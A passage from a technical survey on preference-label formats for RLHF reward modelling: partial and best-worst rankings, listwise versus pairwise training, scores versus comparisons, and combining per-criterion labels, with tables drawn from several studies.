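Instead of ordering the whole list, judges can name only the best response, order the top few, or name the best and the worst. Survey researchers call the last option best-worst scaling. The Plackett-Luce model handles a partial ranking from the top by stopping early, so a best-only label uses only the first step and a top-two label uses the first two. For best and worst, a common model adds a step in which the judge picks the worst of the remaining responses, with the signs of the qualities reversed.

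In these models, a choice among m equally good responses carries as much information about their qualities as 2(1 − 1/m) separate pairwise comparisons. Adding up this information over the choices in each format gives the format's value for a list of five responses.

| Judge's answer | Pairs it settles | Separate comparisons it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 4 | 1.6 |
| Best and worst | 7 | 3.1 |
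| Top two in order | 7 | 3.1 |
| Full ranking | 10 | 5.4 |

Naming the best of several equally good responses always gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however long the list is. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a general version of this for finding a nearly best item by repeated questions. If the judge only names winners, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows at the same rate whether each question shows a large set or a pair. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends the result to recovering a whole ranking.

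Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that when the judge orders the top m items instead of choosing only the best, the number of questions falls by a factor of m. They also find that best-only answers benefit from a larger set when one item is far better than all the others, because a single choice is then strong evidence against every other item. In that case, the number of questions can fall in proportion to the size of the set. Best-only labels therefore suit lists with one clear winner, and are inefficient when a model produces several responses of similar quality.

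Asking a judge to pick only the best and worst responses leaves the middle of the list unordered, which spares the judge the hardest distinctions. With four responses, these two picks determine the order of every pair except the middle two. Developers of many academic datasets collect similar information but waste most of it. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) points out that they score several responses with a reward model, then train only on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.

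### Training on lists and on pairs

Tang and Feng tested whether the discarded information matters. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model and derived the labels for every format from the same five scores. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each format.

They also varied the formula that links labels to rewards. Besides Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, they used a Mallows model, in which a response's chance of winning depends on its place in the true order, not on the size of the reward gap. With one setting, the better of two responses wins two-thirds of the time, whether it is slightly or far better.

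The table shows percentage win rates against older GPT-4 models, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 general instructions, and its adjusted figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Label | Formula | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| All pairs from the top two | Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
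| Best of five | Plackett-Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Top two of five | Plackett-Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Best against worst | Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Best of five | Mallows | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two of five | Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The best list-based method beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 points after adjusting for length, so much of the lead probably reflects longer answers. Changing the formula while keeping the same pairs accounts for 8.5 of the 12.8 points. Tang and Feng also report that the method needed only about 40% of the data to match DPO trained on all of it.

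The Mallows loss may do well because badly mislabelled pairs have little effect on training. It makes its largest updates on pairs with similar rewards, whereas DPO updates most on pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin, some of which are labelling errors.

The gains were uneven elsewhere. On Gemma-2-9B, the top-two Mallows method beat DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval but lost by 2.4 after the length adjustment. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by 17.7 points on AlpacaEval and by about 6 after the adjustment, but by only 0.1 on Arena-Hard. When Tang and Feng had GPT-5-mini judge the Llama results on Arena-Hard, the two Plackett-Luce methods scored 25.1% and 24.9%, slightly below DPO's 25.9%.

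Splitting the ranking into pairs did worst of all. Identifying the best and second-best of five responses gives seven pairs, and DPO trained on all seven did worse on every measure than DPO trained only on the best response paired with the worst. The extra pairs include responses that are closer in quality, which may explain the drop.

The experiment controls for the prompts and the scored responses but not for labelling effort. A reward model that scores responses one at a time does the same scoring whether the label is a full ranking or a best-worst pair. A person does more work to order five responses than to compare two, and may order them less reliably.

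In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compared DPO, which trains on pairs, with its Plackett-Luce version, which trains on rankings. They used lists of five responses scored by a reward model and the same number of training steps for both methods. They then measured how well each trained model's own probabilities reproduced the target order. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Spearman correlation was 0.100 with pairs and 0.113 with rankings. On two other models, the gain was about 0.005.

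As in Tang and Feng's study, the choice of loss function mattered more than the use of rankings. One of the losses that Haldar and colleagues propose, which also uses rankings, raised the three correlations by a further 0.03 to 0.08. Better ranking did not always produce better writing. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, won only 48.6% of comparisons with the same model before this training.

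*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports larger gains over DPO, with average accuracy on six benchmarks 2.5 to 4.8 points higher across three models. But its method also mixes several kinds of preference, such as helpfulness and honesty, so the gains can't be attributed to longer lists alone.

Katkuri and colleagues asked the judge the same number of questions for comparisons as for rankings, though they trained simulated robot arms rather than language models. Four times in each round of training, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, either compared two images of the robot's progress or ranked three to five. The table gives the average success rate over five runs for comparisons and for rankings of four images.

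| Label and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | 84% | 52% | 45% |

Although each ranking contained six pairs, rankings had no consistent advantage over single comparisons. The runs varied so much that only a large effect could have been detected. Katkuri and colleagues also found no significant difference between the Plackett-Luce loss and splitting rankings into pairs at any list length, after correcting for the number of tests. Replacing the four comparisons with a single ranking of three images reduced the success rate on the drawer task from 89% to 49%, but with five runs even that difference was not statistically significant.

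### Ties, cycles and unstable orders

A longer list is more likely to contain near-ties, but the basic Plackett-Luce model doesn't allow ties. If a judge says only that A and B are good and that C and D are bad, four orders fit the verdict. The verdict's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those orders, which is 0.40 with the qualities above. The sum soon becomes unwieldy, since ten responses in two groups of five fit 14,400 orders. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes Mult-DPO, which avoids this sum by minimising a simpler upper bound on the loss. Mult-DPO also accepts more than two grades, so judges can sort responses into several groups without ranking the responses within each group.

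Rankings can hide cycles in a judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were cyclic. A judge who prefers B to C, C to D and D to B would reveal the cycle in three pairwise comparisons. A ranking of the same three responses has to reverse at least one of those preferences, and the record doesn't show which. Pooling rankings from several judges can still produce cycles.

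LLM judges often give different verdicts when the same responses appear in a different order. With two responses, a developer can run the judge once in each order and drop the pairs on which the verdict changes. Five responses have 120 possible orders, so a full check is impractical.

Developers can instead filter out unreliable rankings or allow for them in training. Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* treats the recorded ranking as possibly wrong and adds a correction for the order that would make the loss largest. That order is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, so the method can find it by sorting rather than searching every permutation.

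### Where a longer list stops helping

Most of the benefit in Tang and Feng's study came from the first few responses. With best-only labels and the Mallows formula, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7% for two responses, 50.5% for three and 51.2% for five. Training time grew roughly in proportion to list length, from 1.5 hours for pairs to 3.5 hours for lists of five.

Ranking more of the five responses did not raise the win rate, which was 53.0% when the label ranked only the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for a full ranking. These differences are within the margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add noise because they are harder to order.

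Haldar and colleagues found that results improved steadily with list length up to five, the longest they tried. Their filter had removed lists with close comparisons, which explains at least part of the contrast. Katkuri and colleagues found no single best length. On the button task, rankings of three images did worst under the Plackett-Luce loss, with a success rate of 22%, while rankings of five did worst after splitting, at 7%.

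Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven options, because people can hold only so many in mind. InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded that. Comparing even four responses can be difficult. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on four-way comparisons only about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. If judges often disagree about which of four responses is best, their ranking of the other three is probably not much more reliable.

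## Scoring single responses compared with choosing between them

Unlike a comparison or a ranking, a score can in principle show whether a response is good. Whether it is also a better training signal than a choice between responses depends on how reliably judges can use the scale.

### From a score to a reward

A regression reward model learns to predict the score itself. It is usually a language model with a new output layer, like the reward models that learn from comparisons, but training minimises the squared error:

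loss = (predicted score − judge's score)²

Suppose a judge scores the four train responses 5 for A (correct, brief and polite), 4 for B (long), 3 for D (rude) and 1 for C (wrong). If the reward model predicts 4 for C, the squared-error loss is 9 and training pushes the prediction down. If it predicts 1.5, the loss is 0.25 and training pushes it down one-sixth as hard. When judges disagree about a response, predicting their average score minimizes the loss.

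Scoring therefore gives each response a fixed target. If a judge always picks A over C, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing their rewards apart, whereas under squared error the gap settles at 4, the difference between their scores. Scores are also useful when two responses are equally good, but most developers who train on comparisons discard such pairs.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled scores from a range of 1 to 7 to a range of 0 to 1, and applied the sigmoid function σ to the model's output to keep its predictions in the same range. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one regression model with five outputs, for five qualities that judges had scored separately, and another that predicted only helpfulness.

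Their regression models usually predicted scores between 0 and 4, the range of the training scores, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful" and 3 meant "mostly helpful". Their best comparison-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and none of these rewards can be interpreted on its own. A developer who wants to discard every response below "mostly helpful" can set a threshold of 3 on the regression model, but can only use the comparison-trained model to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

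Scores could also provide a common unit, which Whitfill and Slocum proved is missing from choices alone. If a judge gives the correct arrival time a 5 and the wrong one a 1, but gives two birthday messages a 5 and a 4, the first improvement counts for four times as much as the second. This works only if a point means the same thing on every prompt and from every judge.

### Judges who use the scale differently

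Suppose a strict judge gives response B a 3 and a lenient judge gives response C a 3. Training on these scores pushes the two rewards together, even though both judges would pick B over C side by side. A comparison avoids this problem because each judge applies the same strictness to both responses.

Developers can subtract each judge's average score, but this treats a judge who happened to receive bad responses as a strict one. It also doesn't correct for drift, where a judge becomes stricter or more lenient over time. And if a lenient judge gives both A and B the maximum score of 5, subtracting the average can't show which one the judge liked more.

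Judges use scales very differently. Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers and GPT-3.5-Turbo score the same responses from 1 to 7. The crowdworkers gave a large share of them a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave fewer than 5% a 7 and most a 5 or 6.

When comparisons also record the strength of a preference, an annotator's caution again affects the label, but it changes only the recorded strength, not which response wins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same options as HelpSteer2-Preference, from "slightly better" to "much better". One company's annotators mostly answered "better". Another company's annotators, who labelled the prompts in languages other than English, gave more cautious answers, and their average verdicts clustered around a tie. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the second set of prompts may have been easier,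 making the responses closer in quality.

### Why sorted scores are not the same as choices

There is a simple argument that scores must nevertheless be better. Anyone with a set of scores can sort them to get the result of every comparison, but nobody can recover the scores from the comparisons, because a score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible values and a choice has only two. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information to it, so an estimate based on the sorted order can't be better than the best estimate based on the scores.

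The inequality holds for comparisons derived from scores, but a person who compares two things directly produces new data. If people judged a pair by silently scoring each item and reporting the higher one, direct comparisons would be as accurate as derived ones. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested whether this is so.

They ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people for each task. They randomly assigned each person to give numbers or choose between pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error, and checked both sets against the true answers for the five tasks that had them. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating image search results, the error is the share of answers on which people disagreed. The times are medians for the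 whole task.

| Task | Error, choosing | Error, scoring | Time, choosing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
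| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choosing directly produced less error than scoring in every task and took less time. People who estimated distances in numbers ordered them correctly only slightly more often than chance, while those who compared distances were right 83% of the time. So people don't seem to compare things by scoring each one first.

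The tasks differ from judging a chatbot's responses, though. In most of them, people estimate a physical quantity that few can put a number on, such as the frequency of a note. The two that involve giving an opinion, taglines and search results, are closest to judging responses, and their gaps were only 2 and 5 points.

In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) later designed a statistical test that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. They used it to confirm a significant difference between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores. The test doesn't show which kind is more accurate.

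### Noise per label decides the winner

A lower error per choice isn't enough to make choosing the better method, because each choice also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects combine when a developer uses n labels to estimate the qualities of d items. They assume that a score equals the item's quality plus random noise of standard deviation σ_c, and that a choice follows Thurstone's model with noise σ_o in the perceived difference in quality.

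The result for scores takes one step. Each item receives n/d scores, and the average of that many independent scores has an expected squared error of

σ_c² / (n/d) = σ_c² · d/n

When the choices are spread evenly over all pairs, they prove that the best possible method has an error between two multiples of σ_o² · d/n. The multiples depend on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, but not on n or d.

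Both errors are therefore proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of labels halves both. Which method is better depends only on the noise in each label. If scores are better for 100 labels on ten items, they remain better with more labels or more items, provided there are enough labels for the theorem to apply. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a wider family of choice models that includes Bradley-Terry.

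The theorem's limits are too far apart to show how much noise makes comparisons worse than scores. Even in the most favourable case, the upper limit for comparisons is 400,000 times the lower limit. But the break-even point is easy to calculate for a large set of items of nearly equal quality, where comparisons are better if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. A judge who silently scored both items and reported the higher would have a σ_o of 1.41 times σ_c, because the noise in the two scores adds up. That judge would have to supply 57% more labels than one who reported the scores, and would have to read two items for each label. Comparisons are worth collecting when judges can assess the difference between two items more accurately than they can score either one.

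Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot to choose between scoring and comparison. The developer collects a few labels in each format on items with known answers, measures the noise and picks the format with the smaller expected error. This is harder for qualities such as tone, which have no known answers.

Comparisons, unlike scores, also require a good choice of pairs. In the 2015 theory, comparing every item with every other, or with a single common item, makes the error grow as slowly as possible. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the error per item grows at least with the square of the number of items, d, rather than with d.

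Three of the crowdsourcing tasks had suitable data for testing the theory. The researchers repeatedly drew five participants from each format's group, estimated all the qualities from their answers and compared the estimates with the true values. The table shows averages over 100 draws, with Kendall's rank correlation as the second measure.

| Task | Squared error, choosing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, choosing | Rank correlation, scoring |
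|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Scores did better than choices only on squared error in the spelling task, where the two formats had been closest in error per answer. Shah and colleagues take this as support for the theory. But the difference is 0.008, and the standard deviations between draws were 0.12 and 0.21, so the two formats effectively tied.

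The evaluation also favoured comparisons. The researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before checking it. This gave the comparisons a scale they can't supply themselves, and removed any credit for getting the absolute level right, which is the main thing a score adds.

### Different verdicts on the same responses

Bansal and colleagues studied the same question with language models. They generated five responses to each of 5,200 instructions with Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo score single responses and choose between pairs. Crowdworkers did the same for 500 of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scoring response also won the comparison, with "equal" as a third verdict. The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs for the crowdworkers and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

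Most of the disagreements are pairs of responses that tie under one format but not the other, and fewer are pairs where the two formats favour opposite responses.

| Scores and choices | Crowdworkers | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one format says "equal" | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A seven-point scale produces many ties, and two responses that both deserve a 5 may still differ in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties in comparisons arose differently, because it was told to pick one of the two responses and the researchers recorded "equal" whenever its pick changed after they swapped the order. Nearly half of its comparisons ended this way, so many of its "equal" verdicts may reflect position bias.

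Still, agreement is poor. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time for the crowdworkers and 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where guessing would give 50%. Kappa over all three verdicts is only 0.11 for the crowdworkers and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Among the crowdworkers, disagreement between scores and choices is hard to attribute to the format, because one group of 13 people gave the scores and a different group of 13 made the choices. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the choice format, giving half a point when only one of two labels was "equal". A fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed 63% of the time, so disagreement between the formats was about as large as disagreement between people making choices.

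GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge in both formats, so its inconsistency is better evidence that the format has an effect. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs. In another test, both responses were scored side by side. These scores ranked the responses differently from separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, so seeing the other response can change the ranking even when the labels are scores.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, separated the effect of the format from differences between labelers by having the same people use both formats. Thirty-three computer science students labeled 720 pairs of chatbot responses. Each student scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, compared the same responses in pairs.

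The same student gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time. Two different students agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdicts from scores. Changing the format altered the labels almost as much as changing the person. Some of the difference between formats is probably inconsistency, but the students didn't repeat either format, so we can't tell how much. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 12% of cases, close to the 14% in Bansal and colleagues' study.

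Neither format was clearly more reliable. Weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded comparisons. This differs from the result of the crowdsourcing experiments, perhaps because rating quality on a five-step scale is easier than estimating the distance between two cities.

Students also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev identified the items to which two students gave very different labels, and only about 25% of them overlapped between formats. Combining both kinds of label barely raised agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for the comparisons alone and 0.45 for the combined set.

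To explain why a person's verdict depends on the format, Bansal and colleagues suggest that scoring and comparing draw attention to different qualities, and that this difference decides the outcome when two responses are close. In one of their examples, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense one down. Their summary of the study describes the reverse pattern, with scores favouring dense responses and choices favouring accurate ones. The evidence that the format shifts attention is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of the shift.

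### Ties between scores

A coarse scale hides differences that annotators can see. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

A stronger LLM judge can be better at comparing responses but worse at scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* had two LLM judges assess descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. Both judges compared more accurately than they scored. The stronger judge did 1.4 points better than the weaker one at ranking the attempts but 1.8 points worse at scoring them. The stronger judge gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs derived from its scores were ties. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs.

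Developers can avoid some of these ties. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit before it writes one. If the probabilities are 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, a developer can record the expected score of 4.3 instead of the 4. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, uses this method for judges whose probabilities are available. For Claude models, it averages ten sampled scores instead.

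A second response can also give the judge a reference point. *MENLO* found that judges score more accurately when they see two responses together. It also tried giving judges a few graded examples with each single response. This improved the scores, but on average they still identified the preferred response 15.1 points less often than side-by-side scores given without examples. A developer who needs scores may therefore do better to show the judge two responses and ask it to score each, although the GPT-3.5-Turbo result above suggests that these scores won't match those from separate readings.

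### Reward models trained on matched labels

A fair test of whether scores or preferences train better reward models needs both kinds of label on the same responses. Wang and colleagues built such a dataset for HelpSteer2-Preference. Before comparing two responses, the annotators scored each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The comparisons agreed closely with the scores. The correlation between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases. This agreement is far closer than in the two studies above. One reason is that the annotators had just scored both responses when they chose between them. Averaging across several annotators and removing outliers also helped.

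Agreement between annotators is hard to compare across the formats. The helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa of 0.791, while the comparisons had 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 after. Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.878 as a sign that the comparisons are reliable, although the filtering selects for agreement.

The reward models were trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The RewardBench score is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scores the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

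| Labels used for training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, regular Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained on scores and the best trained on choices performed almost equally well, at 93.0 and 92.7 respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference.

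Training on helpfulness scores first and then on choices gave the best result in the table, and a further adjustment to the model's parameters raised it to 94.1. The developers attribute the gain to complementary information in the two formats, which fits the finding that 45.5% of pairs with equal scores still had a clear preference. But the combined model also had more labels to learn from, and the benefit depended on the loss, since the second stage lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 92.7 with the regular loss.

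In early experiments, the developers derived comparisons from the scores and trained Bradley-Terry models on them, with disappointing results. They also trained models that read both responses at once and picked the better one, and these scored 90.0 at most. The advantage LLM judges gain from seeing both responses together didn't carry over to these reward models.

All these results date from 2024, and by 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider it no longer relevant for strong models, partly because superficial features reveal some of the right answers. In its maths problems, for example, the right answers have a different format from the wrong ones. GPT-4 also chose the winners for some prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Differences of a point or less on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence for either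 type of label. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the same laboratory, Nvidia, collected comparisons on more than 40,000 pairs of responses, without separate scores.

A later experiment on the same two sets of labels appears to favour scores by a wide margin. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, once on scores and once on choices. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward model trained on scores reached 83.2 on RewardBench, and the one trained on choices reached 68.7. They report a much smaller gap for stronger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their figures support this for Qwen (86.5 against 76.1) but not for Gemma (88.1 against 72.3). With Phi-3-small, training on choices gave the better result, 74.1 against 72.4.

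The training was less evenly matched than the labels. The choice models made one pass through their data, or about 106 updates. The score models made two passes, learned from each response separately and kept the pairs that the choice models had to discard, so they received more than four times as many updates. They also learned from scores on five qualities instead of a single choice. To combine the five predictions into one reward, Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that best reproduced human choices on a validation set, so the score models had some help from comparisons too. The choice models used only the regular loss, which does not include the strength of each preference.

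Several models trained on choices scored below 60, where guessing would give 50, suggesting they had barely started to learn. Wang and colleagues had reached 91.5 by training a much larger model on the same choices with the same loss. The experiment is therefore evidence that scores are easier to learn from when the model is small and training is short. It is weaker evidence that scores contain more information about what people prefer. Developers still release both kinds of reward model, and of the six at the centre of *Poolwise*, three learned from comparisons and three from scores.

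## Judging fixed criteria separately

To collect per-criterion labels, developers can write a short list of criteria, such as correctness, brevity and politeness, and have judges use the same list for every prompt. For each criterion, the judges either give a score or make a comparison. Most training methods need a single reward for each response, so the developer, rather than the judge, has to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

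### Combining the criteria

Suppose a judge scores three responses to a question about ticket refunds from 1 to 5 on two criteria.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Sum | Sum with correctness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum. F beats E by 8 to 7 with equal weights, but E wins by 12 to 11 when correctness counts double. They tie when correctness counts one and a half times as much as brevity.

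G can't win with any weights, because it beats E only if brevity counts for more than correctness, and it beats F only if correctness counts for more than twice as much as brevity. A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, so a response that is reasonably good on both can lose.

The developer can avoid this with a constraint that requires a score of at least 4 for correctness. Choosing the briefest of the remaining responses then selects G, because F doesn't meet the requirement.

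Pareto dominance needs no weights. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of E, F and G dominates another, so the method can't rank them. On the train question, A (correct, brief and polite) dominates the other three responses. Each of those fails on a different criterion, so none of them dominates another, and only three of the six pairs have a winner. The method leaves out the pairs that would show how people trade one quality against another.

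Developers can also learn the weights from people's overall choices. The reward is still a weighted sum, and the Bradley-Terry model links it to the choices. If people pick E over F 62% of the time, the gap between the two rewards is 0.5. E is 2 points ahead on correctness and 3 behind on brevity, so twice the weight of correctness minus three times the weight of brevity equals 0.5. One pair isn't enough to determine both weights, but suppose people also compare two equally brief responses and pick the one that is 1 point ahead on correctness 73% of the time. Correctness then has a weight of 1.0, so brevity has a weight of 0.5.

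In *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), annotators answered up to 64 yes-or-no questions about each generated image or video, and a logistic regression fitted to overall human choices gave each question a weight. On the developers' own video test, the weighted sum matched human preference 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best rival. On two older tests, reward models trained on overall choices scored 1 to 2 points higher. The questions made the reward easier to interpret but not consistently more accurate. When the developers used these rewards for DPO, they applied a Pareto filter, which kept a pair only if one item was at least as good as the other on every dimension.

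Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a constraint to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that explains how is more helpful, and the refusal is safer. Crowdworkers compared each pair of responses once on each criterion, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a "cost model" on the harmlessness choices. Comparisons have no natural zero, so the crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Extra terms in the loss push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The language model then learns to

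maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare, so λ works like a weight that nobody has to choose in advance. However, the limit applies only to the average. With d at zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 would satisfy it.

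Developers can wait until after training to decide how much weight to give each criterion. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes Reward Soup, a method that trains one model on a reward for helpfulness and another on a reward for harmlessness, then merges their parameters.

Comparing responses separately on each criterion makes the rewards harder to combine in a weighted sum, because each reward model has its own scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that scale depends on how consistently judges choose. If judges are more consistent about brevity than about correctness, the brevity rewards spread further apart, and equal weights give brevity more influence. Developers can reduce the problem by dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation.

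### Designs from 2023 and 2024

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the location and type of each error in long answers to factual questions. Annotators highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then facts that were wrong or that the source passages didn't support. They also noted any missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each of these three kinds of error.

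The relevance model gives +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, the factuality model does so after each sentence, and the completeness model gives one number for the whole answer. The language model therefore receives most of its reward close to the words it applies to, whereas a holistic reward comes only at the end of the answer.

In Wu and colleagues' study, detailed labels took about four times as long per answer as overall comparisons. Annotators spent about six minutes on each question for either kind of label, but in that time they either marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the detailed labels cost no more because they compare the time per question rather than per answer.

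Before correcting for chance, two annotators agreed on 83% of sentence parts for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness. Three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, so two people labelling at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.60 for completeness. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of held-out comparisons correctly, and a model trained on overall preferences predicted 57.2%, though each model was tested on its own kind of label.

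Annotators preferred the model trained on detailed labels on 30.5% of 200 test questions (61) and the model trained on overall preferences on 24.5% (49), a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in completeness was clearer, at 19.5% against 9.5%.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since the detailed labels both separated the criteria and located the errors. Another experiment, on toxic text, used a single criterion and varied only how often the model received a reward. Rewards after every sentence lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 with one reward for the whole text. Locating errors can help on its own, so separating the criteria may not fully explain the better answers.

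Separate labels let Wu and colleagues raise the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 without collecting new labels, though each setting needed a new training run. Answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. The separate rewards also revealed a conflict between relevance and completeness. Relevance rose for the first 250 training steps while completeness fell, and then both reversed. The rewards also helped diagnose a fault in the rival model, which was trained on overall preferences. That training had greatly reduced factual errors but left more irrelevant and repetitive text than before, which an overall win rate would have hidden.

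UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of LLM judgements, covers four aspects of a response: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used its prompts and had an LLM judge score each aspect from 1 to 5. They chose the winning response by the average of its four scores and made no further use of the separate scores in training.

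Their results suggest that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. UltraFeedback takes four responses and pairs the best with a random one of the other three. With this rule, DPO raised the average score on four benchmarks by 3.6 points. Pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst raised it by 11.1 points. Always preferring a large model's response to a small model's, without using a judge, raised it by 13.7 points, although reward models trained on those pairs did much worse than reward models trained on the others. For DPO, a wide gap in quality between the two responses may matter more than a detailed assessment of them.

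In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) also gave four criteria equal weight but showed the judge both responses at once. In their early tests, an LLM that scored responses one at a time often gave similar responses identical scores.

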